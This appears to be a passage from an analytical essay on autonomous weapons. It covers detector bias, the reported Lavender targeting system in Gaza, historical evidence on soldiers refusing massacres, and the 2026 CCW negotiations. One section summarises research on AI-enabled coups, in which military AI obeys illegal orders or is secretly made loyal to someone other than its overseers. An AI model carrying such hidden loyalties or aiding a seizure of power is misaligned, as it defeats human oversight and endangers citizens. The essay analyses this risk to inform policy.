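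A thermal camera measures heat, and skin of every colour gives off heat in nearly the same way. A drone looking for trucks doesn't use skin to identify them. If its errors fall more heavily on one group, the more likely reason is that people in that group drive trucks similar to the targets.

Clothes and posture could matter more than skin tone for a drone that looks for body shapes. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tests whether pedestrian detectors perform differently depending on leg position, bent elbows, body orientation and hidden joints. Robes can hide the legs, so a detector trained mostly on people in trousers might do worse where many people wear robes. Testing this would be more useful for judging drones than another skin-tone test with car cameras.

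Missing a person also has different consequences for a drone than for a car. For a drone, they depend on what the army uses the detector for.

| Error | Drone that attacks any person it detects | Software that counts civilians before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| It fails to detect a person | The drone doesn't attack that person | The count is too low, and a commander may approve an attack he would have cancelled |
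| It mistakes an object for a person | The drone attacks the object and may hurt people nearby | The count is too high, and a commander may cancel a lawful attack |

If a detector missed darker-skinned people more often, they would be slightly safer from a weapon that attacked people it detected, but in more danger from an army that relied on the detector to count civilians. Other ways of counting civilians have the same problem. SIPRI gives the example of software that estimates their number from phone activity, which would undercount people with little access to phones.

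The pedestrian studies also don't cover the potentially deadly error of classifying a civilian as a fighter. Their detectors only had to find people, because a car should avoid everyone. Even if a drone's detector found people of all racial groups equally well, the software that classifies them could still mistake civilians from one group for fighters more often.

### Lavender and face recognition in Gaza

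The best-known allegations that a military system misidentified people concern Lavender, Israeli decision-support software. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), the officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics each person shared with known militants. Its list of potential targets reportedly included as many as 37,000 people at one point.

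The officers said the military knew that about 10 percent of the people Lavender marked had been marked by mistake, including some with only a loose connection to militant groups. According to a passage of the investigation quoted by Longreads (2024), officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. We don't know how many of those people the military attacked.

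The Israeli military denies much of this. In a statement to the Guardian, which Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes, it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that its analysts must independently verify each target. It also said it attacks only military targets and operatives and follows the rules that limit harm to civilians.

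Fortune couldn't verify the officers' disputed claims, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully check them without access to the systems. It still concludes that the evidence suggests Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Six officers gave similar accounts, which is substantial evidence, but all were anonymous and spoke to the same journalist.

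By the officers' account, Lavender compared people's characteristics with those of known militants. Its errors fell on Palestinians because people had told it to score the population of Gaza. Even if the officers are right, then, Lavender isn't an example of software that makes more mistakes about people with darker skin. Fortune also reports that the training data included some civil defence workers, who do rescue work, and software trained on them could learn to treat similar people as militants. The target profile was therefore a much more important source of group bias than skin colour.

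The human check added its own bias. If officers mainly checked whether the target was male, they could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake but would miss nearly all its mistakes about men.

People also approved the attacks and set the rules for them. The investigation, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes a second system, "Where's Daddy?", that alerted the military when targets entered their family homes. Commanders allowed more civilian deaths per target than before. The military chose to attack these homes, so the relatives who died in the bombings weren't victims of mistaken identity. The investigation also says that automated software miscounted the civilians in targeted homes, the undercounting danger in the table above.

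Israel also used face recognition in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers told the New York Times in March 2024 that it had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. This is evidence that face recognition makes dangerous errors in war, but not that it makes more of them about one racial group, because nearly everyone scanned was Palestinian and there was no other group for comparison.

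### Whether software bias is easier to correct than a soldier's

Defenders of military AI argue that a program's bias is easier to measure and correct than a soldier's, and NIST's work supports this. NIST can run the same software on more than 850,000 photographs and compare the errors by sex and region of birth, whereas Correll's video game could only approximate how people shoot. NIST also reports that some developers have reduced the differences between groups since 2019.

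One simple correction is to set the threshold for the group with the most false matches, as NIST recommends. This protects that group but causes more missed matches in every group. Airport staff can check a traveller the system fails to recognise, but an army that sets a stricter threshold lets some enemy commanders escape, so it has a reason to choose a looser one.

Better training data can reduce bias without that drawback, but training sets are often so large that their demographic make-up is hard to control or even understand, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The paper adds that harm also comes from how people use the software, which retraining doesn't change.

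Correcting errors also requires knowing the right answers. NIST knows whether two photographs show the same person, but an army often doesn't know whether a dead man without a uniform was a fighter. If it counts him as one by default, its tests will miss the errors that matter most, which are civilians mistaken for fighters. Experts told SIPRI that target identification becomes more vulnerable to bias the more it depends on people's behaviour. The defenders' reply is therefore convincing for tanks and fairly convincing for faces, but weak for fighters who look like civilians.

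No public test of any fielded weapon breaks down its errors by racial group. A useful test would need pictures from the weapon's own sensors, taken where the army plans to use it, and reliable knowledge of which people in them were civilians. It would also need a large sample. If a weapon wrongly matched one in 1,000 civilians from one group and two in 1,000 from another, testers would need more than 20,000 civilians from each group to have a good chance of detecting this twofold difference by the usual statistical standards.

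## Whether human soldiers hold back from atrocities

Both sides also rely on claims about how soldiers behave. Critics of autonomous weapons think soldiers' reluctance to kill civilians protects people, and that drones would remove this protection. Arkin thinks soldiers are a large part of the problem. People have rarely refused to take part in atrocities, which supports his view, but a few refusals have mattered a great deal, and even people who killed as ordered have caused their commanders trouble.

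### Why a ruler needs willing soldiers

A ruler who orders a massacre usually needs many people to carry it out. Some of them may refuse, desert, warn the victims or talk to a journalist. Human Rights Watch argues that even hardened troops can eventually turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, and that a leader with autonomous weapons wouldn't have to fear this.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to coups. In the past, anyone trying to seize power needed soldiers to obey him and officials to keep the government running, who could stop him by refusing. If AI replaced them, a head of state could have machines that obeyed even his illegal orders. The machines' builders could also make them secretly loyal to someone else. The machines wouldn't have to outnumber the army, because some past coups succeeded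 with only a few battalions while other troops didn't intervene.

In principle, machines could also be better than soldiers at refusing unlawful orders. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to build military AI that follows the law and won't help with a coup. But this would protect people only as long as the would-be dictator couldn't change the software. It would also require far more capable software than today's attack drones have, since a program that matches images to a target profile can't distinguish a coup from a military exercise.

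Refusal by soldiers has prevented some attacks but not others. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted a KGB commando unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. In Beijing two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government imprisoned him and sent in other units, which killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. One difference is that the Chinese government had time to find replacements, which autonomous drones could give a ruler immediately.

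### How few men refused at Józefów

Human Rights Watch also believes that people have a strong natural resistance to killing. It quotes a retired US Army Ranger who wrote that soldiers will often die before they can overcome it. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a figure that seems to support this. After the Second World War, the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall reported that only 15 percent of the infantrymen he asked had fired at the enemy during an engagement, although 80 percent had the chance. But the military historian Roger Spiller later found little sign that Marshall had collected such statistics. Even if the figure were right, the soldiers might have held their fire because they were afraid to show themselves rather than because they were reluctant to kill.

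Better evidence comes from a massacre whose perpetrators had a choice. In July 1942, Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men, received orders to shoot the Jewish women, children, elderly and sick people of Józefów in occupied Poland. According to the Holocaust Historical Society's *German Police Battalion 101*, the commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, offered to excuse any of the older men who felt unable to do it. About a dozen stepped forward, and the others killed roughly 1,500 people that day.

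More men dropped out once the shooting had started, or made sure they were busy elsewhere. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning estimates that perhaps 10 percent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not become killers. He attributes the others' participation more to careerism and pressure from their comrades than to fear of punishment. According to the LitCharts guide to *Ordinary Men*, Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann refused from the beginning to shoot anyone and told his superiors so in writing. He eventually got a transfer home to Hamburg.

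Browning relied mainly on what the men told West German prosecutors in the 1960s, when they had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance. Another historian, Daniel Goldhagen, read the same records and concluded that most of the men had killed willingly because they hated Jews. The two disagree about why the men killed, but both found that few refused.

A 20 percent refusal rate does little to stop a determined commander. If he needs 400 shooters, he can bring 500 men. Some men at Józefów refused to shoot and kept their consciences clear, but the others still killed the town's Jews.

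### Why the Nazis used gas vans

Many of the men who did shoot at Józefów were badly shaken. They drank heavily that night, and Trapp had wept during the day. Browning argues that the battalion's later operations were planned with this distress in mind. At its next big massacre, auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did most of the shooting. The policemen increasingly cleared ghettos and forced people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, where others would kill them. By Browning's count, the battalion eventually helped kill at least 83,000 Jews.

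Nazi leaders had the same problem on a larger scale. After watching a mass shooting near Minsk in August 1941, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, asked for methods that would be easier on the killers. By the end of the year, the SS was using vans that killed people with exhaust gas. Walter Rauff, the SS officer whose department supplied them, testified in 1972 that the shootings had been a considerable burden on the men and that the vans had relieved them of it. But men still had to remove the bodies, and in May 1942 an SS inspector warned Rauff that this was doing them great psychological harm.

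These efforts are the best evidence that killing civilians at close range troubles even people who go through with it, because the regime would otherwise have had no reason to make them. But the distress rarely made the killers stop. Their superiors worked around it by dividing up the work and finding other methods, without any autonomous machines. A drone that finds its own victims would distance people from the killing more than the vans did, since nobody would have to watch it or handle the bodies.

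### Ethnic killing with willing perpetrators

The organisers of the 1994 Rwandan genocide had no autonomous drones. In about 100 days, soldiers, militiamen and ordinary civilians killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi, with guns, grenades, machetes and clubs. The political scientist Scott Straus estimates in *The Order of Genocide* (2006) that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part. If there were about 200,000 perpetrators, they killed an average of two and a half to four people each.

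These numbers fit both sides' arguments. The genocide did need a huge number of participants, as the restraint argument assumes, but the organisers found them within weeks. Opposition still made a difference in some places. In the southern prefecture of Butare, the prefect, Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, held off most of the killing for about two weeks, which gave some people time to escape to Burundi. Then the government dismissed him, and the massacres spread to Butare. A government with its own drones would not have needed to remove him to carry out the killings.

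More recently, in October 2025, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army, captured the city of El Fasher in Darfur after an 18-month siege. The UN human rights office documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days, according to UN Geneva (2026). *War crimes committed in Sudan's El-Fasher* reports that at least 4,400 people died in the city and over 1,600 on the roads out of it, and that the office believes the true toll for the week-long offensive is significantly higher.

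The UN fact-finding mission for the Sudan (2026) interviewed 320 victims and witnesses from the area and concluded that the RSF intended to destroy the Zaghawa and Fur communities in whole or in part. Survivors heard fighters threaten to kill any Zaghawa they found. At one site near the airport, fighters asked men whether they were soldiers or civilians and killed them regardless of their answer.

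The mission did find one case of restraint. At El Fasher University, a commander known as Abu Lulu went from room to room shooting people until other RSF members stopped him. By then, hundreds of people were dead. His comrades probably saved some lives, but the killing continued elsewhere.

Autonomous drones would have added little to an attack like this, because the RSF had plenty of men willing to do the killing. RSF fighters also raped women and girls on a large scale and looted homes and vehicles, which drones would not have done. This supports Arkin's argument, although a government could use drones for the killing and still send soldiers in afterwards.

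### What American soldiers in Iraq told the Army

El Fasher is an extreme case, and Arkin is more interested in professional armies. He cites a 2006 US Army mental health survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, the first in its series to include questions on battlefield ethics. Seventeen percent of respondents agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reports that only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About 10 percent of respondents admitted mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily.

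The Army's acting surgeon general, Major General Gale Pollock, told reporters that anger was normal in people who had seen their friends die. She said that troops with these attitudes hadn't acted on them, and credited good leadership. That can't be entirely right if a tenth of them admitted mistreating people. But kicking someone is much less serious than killing him, and the survey had no question about whether soldiers had killed civilians unlawfully. It is good evidence of hostile attitudes and minor abuse, but weak evidence about atrocities.

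The answers on reporting comrades bear more directly on the restraint argument. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) found that 44 percent of soldiers in 2006 and 41 percent in 2007 said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Arkin's figures for 2006 imply 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of marines. On either count, a soldier who murders a civilian in front of several others runs a serious risk of being reported, though the risk is smaller than it looks because members of a close unit tend to keep quiet together.

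Warner and colleagues also found that these attitudes can change. In one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers, officers and sergeants led 60- to 90-minute discussions of ethics, using clips from films such as *Platoon*. The researchers surveyed 397 soldiers before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent.

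The study had no comparison group, and violence in Iraq fell sharply over the same months. Since intense combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, calmer conditions could explain part of the improvement. They less easily explain why soldiers became more willing to report misconduct. Soldiers' restraint seems to depend a good deal on what their leaders ask of them, so leaders who want atrocities can presumably also weaken that restraint.

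### Drone pilots who could see their victims

Russian drone pilots across the Dnipro River from the Ukrainian city of Kherson began systematically attacking civilians in July 2024. In less than a year, they killed almost 150 people and injured hundreds, according to *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN-appointed Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine. The commission interviewed 91 people from the area and worked out where 124 videos of attacks had been filmed. It concluded that the attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

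The pilots knew whom they were attacking. Most attacks took place in daylight, and the videos show that the pilots had a clear view of people walking, cycling or waiting for a bus. Some waited for a car to stop and the passengers to open the doors before dropping an explosive. They also attacked ambulances. UN News (2025) reported that by October 2025 the commission had found such attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river and concluded that their purpose was to drive people from their homes. Russia didn't answer the commission's questions about the attacks or cooperate when the commission tried to check Russian claims that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians.

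The drone attacks in Kherson are strong evidence that having a person watch through a camera doesn't protect civilians when commanders want them dead. We can't tell from these attacks how many pilots refused, because there is no strike video when a pilot turns his drone away. But enough pilots took part to keep the attacks going for months. Distance may have made this easier. Arkin himself worries that people who kill from far away can avoid thinking of their victims as human, and a person who only approves targets from a list, as Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza, is even further removed.

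Software could probably take over much of what these pilots did. Telegram channels linked to their units announced that any vehicle in a "red zone" was a legitimate target, and one post warned that "everything that moves will be destroyed". A drone could follow that rule with software that can do no more than detect people and vehicles.

### What fewer participants would change

A campaign like the one in Kherson, where a pilot had to fly each drone, would take fewer trained people if the drones were autonomous. The provincial governor reported about 3,300 drone attacks in one 30-day period in the summer of 2024, which killed seven people and injured 112. That is roughly 470 attacks for each death, though not all of them were aimed at people.

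Fewer participants also means fewer possible witnesses. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers, and nearly everyone who took part or knew about it obeyed or kept quiet. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, was an exception. He landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, had the villagers flown out, and reported the killing. Commanders then ordered a halt. The public learned of the massacre mainly because Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who had heard about it from men who were there, wrote to members of Congress a year later.

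A small chance that any one person will talk adds up when many people know. If each participant in a massacre independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 percent with 500 participants, but under 10 percent with ten. Survivors, satellite images and wreckage could still expose the crime, but investigators would have fewer insiders to tell them who ordered it.

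Some perpetrators don't want secrecy, though. RSF fighters filmed themselves killing people, and the Russian channels published videos from the drones to frighten the population into leaving. A government with the same aim would probably keep the cameras on its autonomous drones and publish the footage itself.

How much protection people would lose therefore depends on who the victims are. Soldiers seem most likely to refuse to shoot people like themselves, such as protesters in their own capital, and least likely to refuse when their leaders have taught them to despise the victims. If so, autonomous drones would remove more protection from the children of a dictator's own supporters, if he tried to suppress them, than from the victims of a militia like the RSF, which easily found men to kill the Zaghawa.

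## What law and military policy forbid, and whether that holds

International law already prohibited the massacre in El Fasher. Sudan joined the Genocide Convention in 2003, and the laws of war bind armed groups such as the RSF as well as governments. The same killings would be just as illegal if drones carried them out. Governments disagree mainly about whether existing law is enough to deal with careless or unpredictable uses of autonomous weapons, and whether new rules would change what armies do.

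### What is already illegal

International humanitarian law applies to all weapons, including those invented after governments wrote it. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime whether the attacker uses a rifle or an autonomous drone. Indiscriminate attacks are also illegal, even if the attacker does not want to kill civilians. A commander who sent drones to attack everything that moved in an inhabited town would break the law no matter how well the software worked.

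The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or harming them in certain other ways, with the intent to destroy the group in whole or in part. The ban applies in peace and war, and to private citizens as well as rulers. It also covers attempts and complicity, so an engineer who knowingly built an ethnic target profile for a massacre could be guilty even if someone else launched the drones.

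Intent to destroy the group is usually the hardest part of genocide to prove. The International Court of Justice infers it from a pattern of killings only when there is no other reasonable explanation. An autonomous weapon could make intent easier to prove, because a target profile that describes an ethnic group is a written record of whom the attacker meant to kill. An attacker who sent drones to the group's neighbourhood to kill anyone there would leave no such record in the software. Prosecutors could still charge him with crimes against humanity, which require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians but no intent to destroy a group.

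The law is much weaker on biased errors. If software mistakes one group's civilians for fighters more often than another's, the resulting deaths are neither genocide nor a deliberate attack on civilians, because nobody intended to kill civilians. They may break no rule if the commander took all feasible precautions and didn't know about the pattern. Humanitarian law sets no maximum error rate, and no specific rule requires the rate to be similar for different groups.

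### The duty to review new weapons

A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to check whether each new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. In principle, an army's lawyers would use this review to stop a drone that can't tell farmers from soldiers. But each government reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result, and no outside body checks it. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey haven't joined the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons anyway under its own policy. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the CCW's expert group that each state should conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations.

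Software updates create a further gap, because an update can turn a drone with terminal guidance into an autonomous weapon. An army could therefore review the original drone properly and never review the updated version. In December 2025 the expert group's draft, *Rolling text* (2025), called for a review whenever a modification significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. In September 2026 the United States and France both listed the review of modified weapons as unfinished work, according to *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting.

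### What the expert group agreed in 2026

The expert group's final report contains "elements" for a possible future agreement. They are not binding, and Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new obligations. But Russia, China, India and the United States all accepted them, and they are much more detailed than the 11 guiding principles the group agreed on earlier.

The definition depends on what a weapon can do. The group's chair told delegates that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. On his reading, a drone with both a manual and an autonomous mode would count as an autonomous weapon even if its owner called the autonomous mode a backup.

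The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group that people have picked out. A weapon is autonomous if its software may attack any tank it finds, but apparently not if planners have identified one tank formation and sent the weapon against it. The distinction is sensible for a single column on a road, but an army could stretch it by treating everything in a valley as one enemy formation.

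The elements restrict weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law. The July draft also prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects couldn't be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The paragraph with this prohibition seems to have still been in the text on the last day, when Turkey listed it among those worded as obligations. An army that didn't know how its drones would behave in snow would have trouble meeting this standard in a populated area.

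The elements also require control and human judgement to ensure that attacks are legal. Italy told the preparatory meeting that people can exercise both "directly or indirectly", and Turkey said the wording shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct control. So a commander could probably meet the requirement by setting the area, time and target profile before launch, without approving any individual target.

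Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for changes in the final session that removed mentions of design and development, ethical considerations, and whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable from the report on the talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, says the two countries also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. People familiar with the closed talks told the Washington Post that the American and Russian delegations, with about ten lawyers each, made changes for some 15 hours, faster than smaller delegations could follow.

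An explicit requirement that weapons be "predictable", which the ICRC had wanted alongside the ban, would have given armies something definite to test. Without it, each army decides for itself how much uncertainty is too much. Losing the word may still matter less than it seems, because the ban covers weapons whose effects can't be anticipated, and that would include unpredictable ones. Human Rights Watch also says the text now covers only humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict. The text would therefore do little to protect protesters if their government used autonomous drones against them in peacetime.

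The December draft said that states should take measures to prevent and reduce unintended bias, including in data sets, "as much as possible". This clause probably survived in some form, because Human Rights Watch doesn't list it among the cuts and the chair said the final report kept a broad range of measures to reduce risk. Even in the draft, it was only a recommendation, and it didn't mention race or say how an army should measure bias. Only about a third of the 45 states whose views the UN Secretary-General published in 2024 mentioned algorithmic, racial, gender or data bias.

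### The missing ban on targeting people

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supported the July draft as a starting point for negotiations but objected to two omissions. The draft didn't ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer included a limit from earlier versions that would have restricted autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. The ICRC wrote that it could hardly envisage realistic combat in which using these weapons against people wouldn't create a significant risk of breaking the law. It also warned that police forces, armed groups and terrorists might get them.

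The ICRC proposed a sentence to fix each omission. Together, these sentences would have ruled out the drones Russell fears and most drones that might mistake a hunter for a fighter. Without them, an army can still send an autonomous drone to look for soldiers.

On 25 August, the heads of the UN and the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines autonomously targeting people. Larson (2026) reported in *World must rein in autonomous weapons* that experts knew of no confirmed case of this, although Ukraine's former defence minister says it has already happened. In November, the ICRC was still asking governments for a ban.

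### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on new rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

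*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his tone is not neutral, but other accounts agree on the main points. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". By Friday afternoon, they were discussing a "framework protocol" without seeming to know what that was.

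At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" under the text. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer included the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions. The conference's Swiss president confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

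The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Turkish news site Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that a binding treaty was still possible. Løvold correctly objects that Russia or the United States can veto one, as they could before. Two more years is a long time for a technology that is changing this fast, and a treaty agreed in 2028 would also need time to enter into force.

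Russia and the United States both opposed binding rules, but diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. The same article says that China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or were open to one. It is confusing on Europe, because it describes European and NATO states as supportive or open but also lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law. In September France had told the preparatory meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate.

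No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its disarmament committee calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. CIVICUS's *Killer robots* gives 152 votes in favour of a resolution on the subject in 2023 and 166 in 2024, when only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Stop Killer Robots gives 156 for 2025. The texts differed, so these numbers don't measure a trend. General Assembly resolutions don't create binding treaty rules, but the votes suggest that supporters could find plenty of countries for a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as happened with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties.

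### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide how to exercise it. The United States wants more work on how existing rules apply, and suggests that governments voluntarily share how they follow them. India fears that new rules could stigmatise useful technology.

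These governments have a good argument. The law already forbids armies to use a weapon they can't direct at a military target, so any treaty would partly repeat it. A commander willing to ignore the ban on killing civilians would probably ignore a second ban. And if recognition software eventually becomes better than soldiers at sparing civilians, a treaty based on the software of 2026 could keep armies from using the improved version.

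Supporters of a treaty answer that general rules leave too much for each army to decide. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted negotiations to finish within a year, before autonomous weapons became established in military practice.

A specific ban would also be easier to apply than the general rules. To judge an attack under those rules, a court has to establish what the commander knew and how much civilian harm he expected, usually from records that only his army holds. Under a ban on target profiles that describe people, an army's lawyers could reject a weapon before anyone bought it. But the ban would be very hard to enforce against an army that didn't want to follow it, because outsiders can't see a target profile by looking at a drone, and the army could change the profile the day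 after an inspection.

### What governments' own policies allow

The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised publicly in January 2023. It requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each target. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive that review if there is an urgent military need.

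The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* points out that this policy is not a ban, although many news reports describe it as one. American officials have said that the United States might be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors did. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to the Washington Post, but the Pentagon had not published a new version by late September.

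Russia says each state should choose its own form of human control, which would permit almost anything. Russia could argue that even the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia was under human control, since people had chosen its destination. Israel opposes binding rules and says existing law is sufficient. Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu, says the CCW's work shouldn't become a step towards a binding treaty.

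China sounds more favourable, having told the preparatory meeting that it supports developing rules for emerging technologies. But in a 2022 paper for the CCW, it classed autonomous weapons as unacceptable only if they had several features at once, including being impossible to stop after launch and able to evolve by learning on their own. Hardly any weapon would meet that description, so China could support a ban on unacceptable weapons without giving up much.

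Ukraine's openness to a protocol is harder to explain, because its leaders also want autonomous drones and have tested them. Ukraine may expect a treaty to still allow attacks on Russian fuel depots and vehicles, as the ICRC's proposals would in many cases. Or it may want to stay on good terms with the European governments that send it weapons.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies can also restrict how militaries use their software. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control such weapons, though he accepted that countries might eventually need them to defend themselves.

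At the end of February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said preserved human responsibility for the use of force. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

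Anthropic's restriction would have had little effect on the drones in Ukraine, which use small recognition programs rather than large language models. It also didn't cover decision-support systems. The Washington Post reported that the American military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The dispute shows that a company can create difficulties for a government that removes a safeguard, but they won't last long if the government can switch to another supplier.

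### Which killings rules could prevent

Rules work best on an army that wants to avoid killing civilians and has lawyers, engineers and commanders who will apply them. Such an army could obey limits on where and how long its drones fly, and retest them after every update, without much trust in its enemy. Rules could also require it to measure whether its software mistakes civilians from one ethnic group for fighters more often than civilians from other groups. The 2026 elements come closest to addressing such accidents, but their bias clause would need to be far more specific.

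A treaty may not restrain a government that is planning a massacre. Rwanda joined the Genocide Convention in 1975, but its government still organised the genocide of 1994. A treaty might still make autonomous weapons harder to get. Syria joined the ban on chemical weapons in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals for destruction under international supervision. This probably prevented some attacks, but investigators later found that Syrian forces had continued to use sarin and chlorine.

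Autonomous drones would be harder to remove from a country's arsenal than sarin. Russell's proposed ban on mass production might cover drones built to kill autonomously, but armies could also convert many of the remotely piloted drones they already own. Inspectors would struggle to tell which ones had been converted.

Even law-abiding governments may abandon a ban when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began leaving the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack, and Ukraine, already under attack, said it was suspending its obligations. Most members stayed, but the countries that left were among those most likely to need mines. A country leaving a ban on autonomous weapons could rearm much faster, because it might only need to update its drones.
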